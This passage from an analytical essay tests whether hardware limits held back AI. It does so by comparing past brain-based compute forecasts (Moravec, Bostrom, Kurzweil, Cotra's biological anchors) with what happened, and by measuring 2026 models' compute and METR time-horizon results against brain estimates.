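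Cunningham and colleagues report that staff numbers at leading AI companies also grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Some of the progress that the studies attribute to algorithms therefore came from a much larger workforce.

### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of programs that learn by trial and error, made the best-known argument for putting computing power first in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) summarises the essay as arguing that AI researchers kept trying to build their own knowledge into programs, while breakthroughs came more often from simple methods that could make use of more computation. Sutton's two examples were search and learning.

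The histories of speech recognition and Cyc both fit this account, because learning from data eventually outperformed knowledge entered by hand. Samuel Albanie, who defends the compute-first view today, drew the same lesson when a simpler system beat his own designs. But that system also used methods and data that did not exist in 1976, so its success doesn't show what Moravec's colleagues could have done with faster machines.

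Brooks replied to Sutton within days, arguing that human ingenuity had moved into the design of networks and the preparation of data. A convolutional network, for example, works well because its designers knew that an object stays the same when it moves across an image. Patel and Han's results partly support Brooks, since the largest gain they measured came from choosing text. But the newest collections rely on programs that learn which text helps a model most, so learned methods are replacing some of that human work too.

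*AI Generations* (2025) argues that new algorithms were the limiting factor in AI's first decades and that computing power played a supporting role. It cites programs that did well at medical diagnosis and chemical analysis on limited machines. Mycin and Dendral were good at these tasks, but they show only that some narrow problems needed little computing. They are poor evidence about abilities such as vision and conversation, because the methods that eventually worked for those needed far more.

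Sutton's claim is easier to defend than Moravec's "With enough power anything will fly", because Sutton asks for methods that improve with more computation. Gundlach's results show that the choice among such methods can still matter a lot. LSTMs improve with scale, but by the 2023 estimate they would need about 3,360 times as much computation as the best methods. With training compute growing fivefold a year, developers without the transformer would have been about five years behind. The theorem provers of the 1970s would have gained much less from waiting for more computing power, because their searches grew exponentially.

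## Forecasts based on brain estimates, and today's models compared with the brain

If slow hardware held AI back, human-level ability should follow fairly soon after researchers get machines as powerful as a brain. Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil each combined a value for N with the trend in computer prices to predict when such machines would exist. Most of their dates have now passed, so we can use the forecasts to test both the hardware view and the arithmetic behind it.

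### Hardware forecasts and their outcomes

Moravec's earliest forecast was his most optimistic. He recalled in 2004 that when he first wrote up the argument in 1974, the price of a transistor had been falling a hundredfold per decade. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could link a million single-chip computers in about ten years, for a few billion dollars, and that researchers would develop the programs on the machine as it grew. Nobody funded such a project, and by the end of the 1970s he expected a supercomputer of the same power in about 20 years, if AI received as much effort as the weapons laboratories. By the mid-1980s even that seemed unlikely, and he began to forecast when ordinary buyers could afford computing power equal to the brain's.

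The table compares the main hardware forecasts with what happened. Kurzweil's date comes from *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky listed such predictions to argue against them.

| Forecast | Operations per second | Machine and date predicted | When such machines existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, mid-1970s | 10^12 | Special project, by the mid-1980s | Supercomputers, by 1997 |
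| Moravec, late 1970s | 10^12 | Supercomputer, by about 2000 | By 1997 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | Supercomputer, by about 2010 | Early 2000s |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10^13 | $10,000 computer, 2020 to 2030 | Mid-2010s, with graphics cards |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 | Supercomputer, 2004 to 2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^17 | Supercomputer, 2015 to 2024 | About 2018 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | $1,000 computer, in the 2020s | Early 2020s, with graphics cards |
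| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2 × 10^16 | $1,000 computer, 2023 | Not by 2023 |

The supercomputer forecasts did well, apart from the one that depended on an Apollo programme. Supercomputers reached 10^13 operations per second before 2008, the date Yudkowsky relies on when he says Moravec "just about nailed" the 1988 prediction. Moravec recalled several that had passed that speed by the early 2000s, and in 2004 Virginia Tech built one from 1,100 Apple computers for about $6 million.

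How cheap machines compare with the forecasts depends on whether one counts graphics cards or only general-purpose processors. A graphics card that cost about $600 in 2023 could do roughly 10^14 low-precision operations a second, which meets Moravec's 1998 forecast but is less than 1 per cent of Kurzweil's. But Moravec made his forecast in MIPS, a measure of general-purpose processor speed, and the ordinary processor in a $1,000 computer still runs at well under 1 per cent of his 100 million MIPS. Graphics cards are the fairer comparison for neural networks, which consist mostly of the arithmetic these cards do best.

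The forecasters were less exact about what AI would be able to do. In 1988 Moravec expected human-level AI around 2010, when he thought the first supercomputers would match the brain. By 1998 he expected computers suitable for humanlike robots in the 2020s. Kurzweil has long predicted that a machine will pass Turing's imitation game in 2029. Bostrom set out a case for superhuman AI by 2033, but added in 2008 that he gave it less than a 50 per cent chance.

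### Brain-scale hardware without human-level AI

Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's 10^14 operations per second in 2005. Bostrom allowed ten years for AI researchers to get such machines, a period that ended around 2015. In 2017 a laboratory could buy a single V100 chip with the same nominal speed for roughly $10,000. Human-level AI did not follow within a year or two of any of these dates.

This refutes the idea that a machine with Moravec's value of N quickly leads to human-level AI. But computing power may be necessary even if it isn't sufficient, so this doesn't refute the claim that early AI failed for lack of hardware, which requires only that machines far below N were too slow.

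Defenders of the hardware view have three replies, whose force has changed over time. One is that AI researchers in 2005 could not experiment on the few machines above 10^14, because those machines were being used for physics. This was true then, but the reply no longer held once a single chip was as fast.

Another is cost. In 1998 Moravec expected the next decade's supercomputers to be more than powerful enough to imitate a person, but saw no reason to tie up a $20 million machine imitating just one when people were plentiful and cheap. That makes sense for a finished program that needs 10^14 operations per second, since every copy would occupy a supercomputer, but less sense for research. The first human-level program would have been worth far more than $20 million, even if it ran on only one machine.

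The best reply is that a machine that could run a mind in 2005 would still have been far too slow to train one. Suppose a learning program has to do as much computation as a brain does in growing up. At 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, that is 10^24 FLOP, which would have taken Blue Gene/L about 120 years at full speed and would take a V100 more than 300. Moravec knew that training a mind would need bigger computers than running one, but his dates did not allow for it.

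The forecasters misjudged software as well as hardware. Bostrom expected the software to come from neuroscience, perhaps by 2012, through imitation of the brain's learning rules. He wrote that back-propagation worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly, because training time rose dramatically with size. Back-propagation turned out to be the method that worked, but nobody in 1998 had a computer that could show this, so his mistake is what we would expect if the development claim is true.

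### The biological anchors model

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, built a forecast around training. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked when somebody could afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She started from Carlsmith's middle estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. Engineers' products tend to be less efficient than their natural counterparts, so she assumed that the model would need ten times as much, or 10^16 FLOP for each "subjective second", the time it takes to handle as much material as a person does in a second. A network of that kind would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters. The training computation is then

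training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

The middle term, which Cotra calls the horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model was an improvement. It may be a second for predicting the next word and could be years for running a company. With a horizon of 30 seconds and about one example per parameter, the formula gives 10^16 × 30 × (3 × 10^14), or about 10^32 FLOP. Cotra called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

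She combined this approach with other ways of guessing the total from biology. The medians and weights below come from Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*.

| Anchor | Basis | Median training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32, plus a large margin | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 to 1,000 seconds per example | 10^32 | 65% for all three horizons |
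| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
| Evolution | Everything that animals' nervous systems have ever computed | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 per cent covers the chance that all the anchors are too low. Cotra then estimated how fast methods would improve, chips would get cheaper and budgets would grow. She found a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2031 and a 50 per cent chance by 2052.

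Cotra distrusted the lifetime anchor, which is the closest to Moravec's way of thinking, because a baby starts with abilities that evolution gave it and existing models learned far more slowly than people. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text. She also argued that if so little computation were enough, some rich company would already have spent the money. This argument has weakened, since companies spent far more on training over the next few years and found it worthwhile.

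### The dispute over the anchors

Yudkowsky's essay takes the form of a dialogue, partly with an imaginary Moravec. Its main objection is that human-level AI needs less computing power as researchers learn more. Biology supplies one data point, from a process that works quite differently. Yudkowsky says that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but that nobody would forecast AI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

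The comparison with energy shows that matching a brain's use of some resource does not necessarily matter. But computation is a better guide than energy, because neural networks improve fairly regularly when developers train them with more computation, while a computer's ability has no such relationship to how much electricity it uses.

Yudkowsky also gives a reason to expect machines to need less than N. A neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do a huge number of things at once. A fast processor can do a thousand parallel steps one after another, but a thousand slow parts can't always reproduce a long sequence of steps. Some tasks should therefore need much less computing power on a computer than in the brain, and the reverse is less common. Yudkowsky also proposes a test of Moravec's position. If engineers find the right program soon after they have the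 hardware, supercomputers should have matched a spider's vision and agility long ago.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's method gives a rough upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive. If training an enormous network would work, then by the time somebody can afford it, somebody will have built transformative AI that way or more cheaply. This argument holds even if the machine doesn't resemble the brain, but only if such training would work, which Yudkowsky doubted. He mostly expected GPT-3's design to stop improving not far above GPT-3's level, however large developers made it. Models of the same general kind have since gone far beyond that level, which favours Karnofsky.

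Another of Yudkowsky's challenges held up better. He argued that if methods smoothly double in efficiency every few years, a network from before the transformer should match GPT-2 with only about twice the computation. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, LSTMs needed far more than that even at small scale.

In 2022 the writer Scott Alexander reviewed the exchange in *Biological Anchors*. He quotes a reply from the researcher Carl Shulman that researchers generally find new methods once they have enough computing to experiment with them, which is close to the development claim. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether a chatbot like Eliza, a 1960s program that answered with stock phrases, could ever compete with GPT-3 through scale. Mark Xu answered that each method has a range in which more computing helps, and that better methods extend the range. Xu's answer is sensible, but accepting it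 means giving up Moravec's claim that the brute-force solutions of the 1970s were ready and lacked only computing power.

Another objection is based on Platt's law, a half-serious rule that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away. Moravec's 1988 forecast and Kurzweil's 2001 forecast both put it 22 years away, and Cotra's put it 32 years away. Yudkowsky suspected that people using models with so many adjustable inputs end up with whatever date seems respectable. Karnofsky thought the forecasts fit the law loosely, and that "a few decades" had been a good answer for several decades. He found Moravec's 1988 forecast impressive compared with the common view that AI was nowhere near.

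In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander blamed Cotra's late date for human-level AI on the growth rates she had assumed. She had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew about 10.7-fold, mostly because methods improved much faster than she had assumed. When the analyst John Crox put the measured rates into a later version of the model, its date moved to 2030. Alexander thought the structure of the forecast had held up well and that one bad input had made the date wrong.

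A published reply rejected this defence, arguing that multiplying rough guesses works only if each guess is within a small factor of the truth. It said the evolution anchor, whose total comes almost entirely from worms, showed that the guesses were unrealistic. It also disputed Alexander's claim that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, arguing that two absurd extremes don't make the middle trustworthy. Finally, it cited models that reason at length before they answer, which spread from 2024, as the kind of new method Yudkowsky had predicted.

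The reply is right that cancelling errors prove little, though it calls Cotra's forecast wrong before transformative AI has arrived. In any case, the dispute provides little evidence about N, because a forecast of this kind could be accurate to within a few years even with a badly wrong value for the brain. Suppose Cotra's brain estimate was a hundred times too low. A larger model needs more computation for each example and also more examples, so the training total would rise about 10,000-fold. That would delay the date by less than four years at growth of 10.7-fold a year, or by about seven years at the slower rate Cotra expected.

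### Today's models compared with the brain

The rule of two FLOPs per parameter for each token counts only active parameters, those the model uses for that token. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026 with its parameters free to download, has about a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion at a time. People speak about 2.5 words a second, or 3.3 tokens. To talk at that speed the model needs

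2 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 3.3 ≈ 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s

This is 1/5,000 of Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain and 1/50 of the lowest value in his range. It is equivalent to 200 million neurons, about as many as a rat has, by Moravec's rule of 1,000 instructions per second per neuron.

The comparison understates the model's computation, because current models often write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. If this model produces 10,000 such tokens and then a 100-word reply, which a person would take 40 seconds to speak, it averages 1.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s over those 40 seconds, just inside the lower end of Carlsmith's range. A machine running at a million FLOP/s would take about 99 days to produce the reply without the reasoning and 20 years with it, assuming it could store the model's trillion parameters.

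To hold a conversation, a good current program needs about 200,000 times the computing power of a 1-MIPS machine, or 16 million times if it reasons first. Both factors are smaller than the 100 million that Moravec calculated from the retina. But the program doesn't do everything a brain does, and nobody has shown that its design is close to the most efficient possible. The leading companies don't publish the sizes of their models, which may be larger.

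The brain has 100 to 1,000 times as many synapses as Kimi K2.5 has parameters. Cotra treated synapses and parameters as roughly alike because each holds an adjustable strength that the system uses now and then. When the model produces text at speaking speed, it uses the average parameter about once every ten seconds, which matches the low end of Carlsmith's range for how often a synapse receives a spike. However, a synapse may store more than one number, and it changes throughout life, while a model's parameters stay fixed after training.

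The comparison looks very different for training. The table shows the computation used in several training runs, divided by a brain's computation over 32 years, for three values of N. Developers rarely publish how much computation a training run used, so the figures for the later runs are estimates by outsiders.

| Training run | FLOP | Lifetimes if N is 10^14 | If N is 10^15 | If N is 10^17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
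| GPT-3, 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| Google's PaLM, 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25 | 2.5 | 0.025 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 200 | 20 | 0.2 |
| xAI's Grok 4, 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 5,000 | 500 | 5 |

Around 2022, the largest training runs passed the amount of computation a brain performs in a human lifetime, based on Carlsmith's middle estimate. Even based on the top of his range, they had passed it by 2025. General ability rose quickly over the same years, which fits the hardware view far better than the slow progress in the decade after Blue Gene/L did. It also suggests that training compute was the right quantity to compare with the brain.

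The match is loose, however, because the possible dates of the crossing span several years and developers were improving their methods and data throughout. If Alexander's rate held for six years, effective compute, measured in 2020 methods, has grown from GPT-3's 3 × 10^23 to roughly 5 × 10^29. That is above Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor and about 200 times below her median for the short-horizon anchor. If transformative AI arrives in the next year or two, the lifetime anchor, which she trusted least, will have been among the closest.

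In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that an AI researcher better than any human team would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They based this on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, and made little use of brain estimates.

### Abilities in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's original chart, this length doubled about every four months. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue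 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

These gains surprised even people who study them for a living. In January 2026 the best model could do software tasks of about five hours, and Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. A new model reached about 12 hours in February, though that estimate was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 5 to 66 hours. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she expected more than 100 hours, though she doubted that METR could write enough hard tasks to measure it.

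The trend is more certain than the individual task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a consistent error in the human times could change the lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way. Everyday work is also messier than a test. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared lengths extrapolated from METR's chart with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated lengths were 33 and 41 times too long.

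The same models make mistakes about pictures that few people would make. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tested them on 2,876 questions that people find easy, covering skills such as counting, reading text in images and tracking objects. It found consistent weaknesses, even though the models do well on older tests that use images. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual puzzles. Of these, 53 per cent came from misperceiving what was in the picture, 41 per cent from misjudging something the picture only implied, such as an object hidden behind another, and only 5 per cent from faulty logic.

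Current models write software for hours at a time but miscount objects in a picture. This is consistent with Moravec's view that seeing and moving take most of the brain's computing power, while deliberate reasoning needs much less. On that view, a machine with less computing power than a brain should reason well before it sees well, and current models run on a small fraction of most estimates of the brain's computing power.

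The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the resemblance suggests. Both tests consist entirely of visual questions, so the errors were bound to be mostly visual. Moravec's view also doesn't explain the models' other weakness. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that nobody has suggested takes as much computing as sight.

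The way these models are trained could explain both weaknesses more simply. Developers train them mostly on text, then reward them for answers that a program can check, which is easy in mathematics and coding but hard when success is a matter of judgement. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* found that when at least five models failed the same puzzle, typically 80 per cent of them failed for the same reason. Similar training could produce these shared mistakes, but so could too little computing for images. Letting a model reason for longer would not show which is the cause, because that mostly adds computation after the model has turned the picture into numbers. A better test would be to give one model much more computing for converting the picture, keep its training data the same, and see whether the errors disappear.
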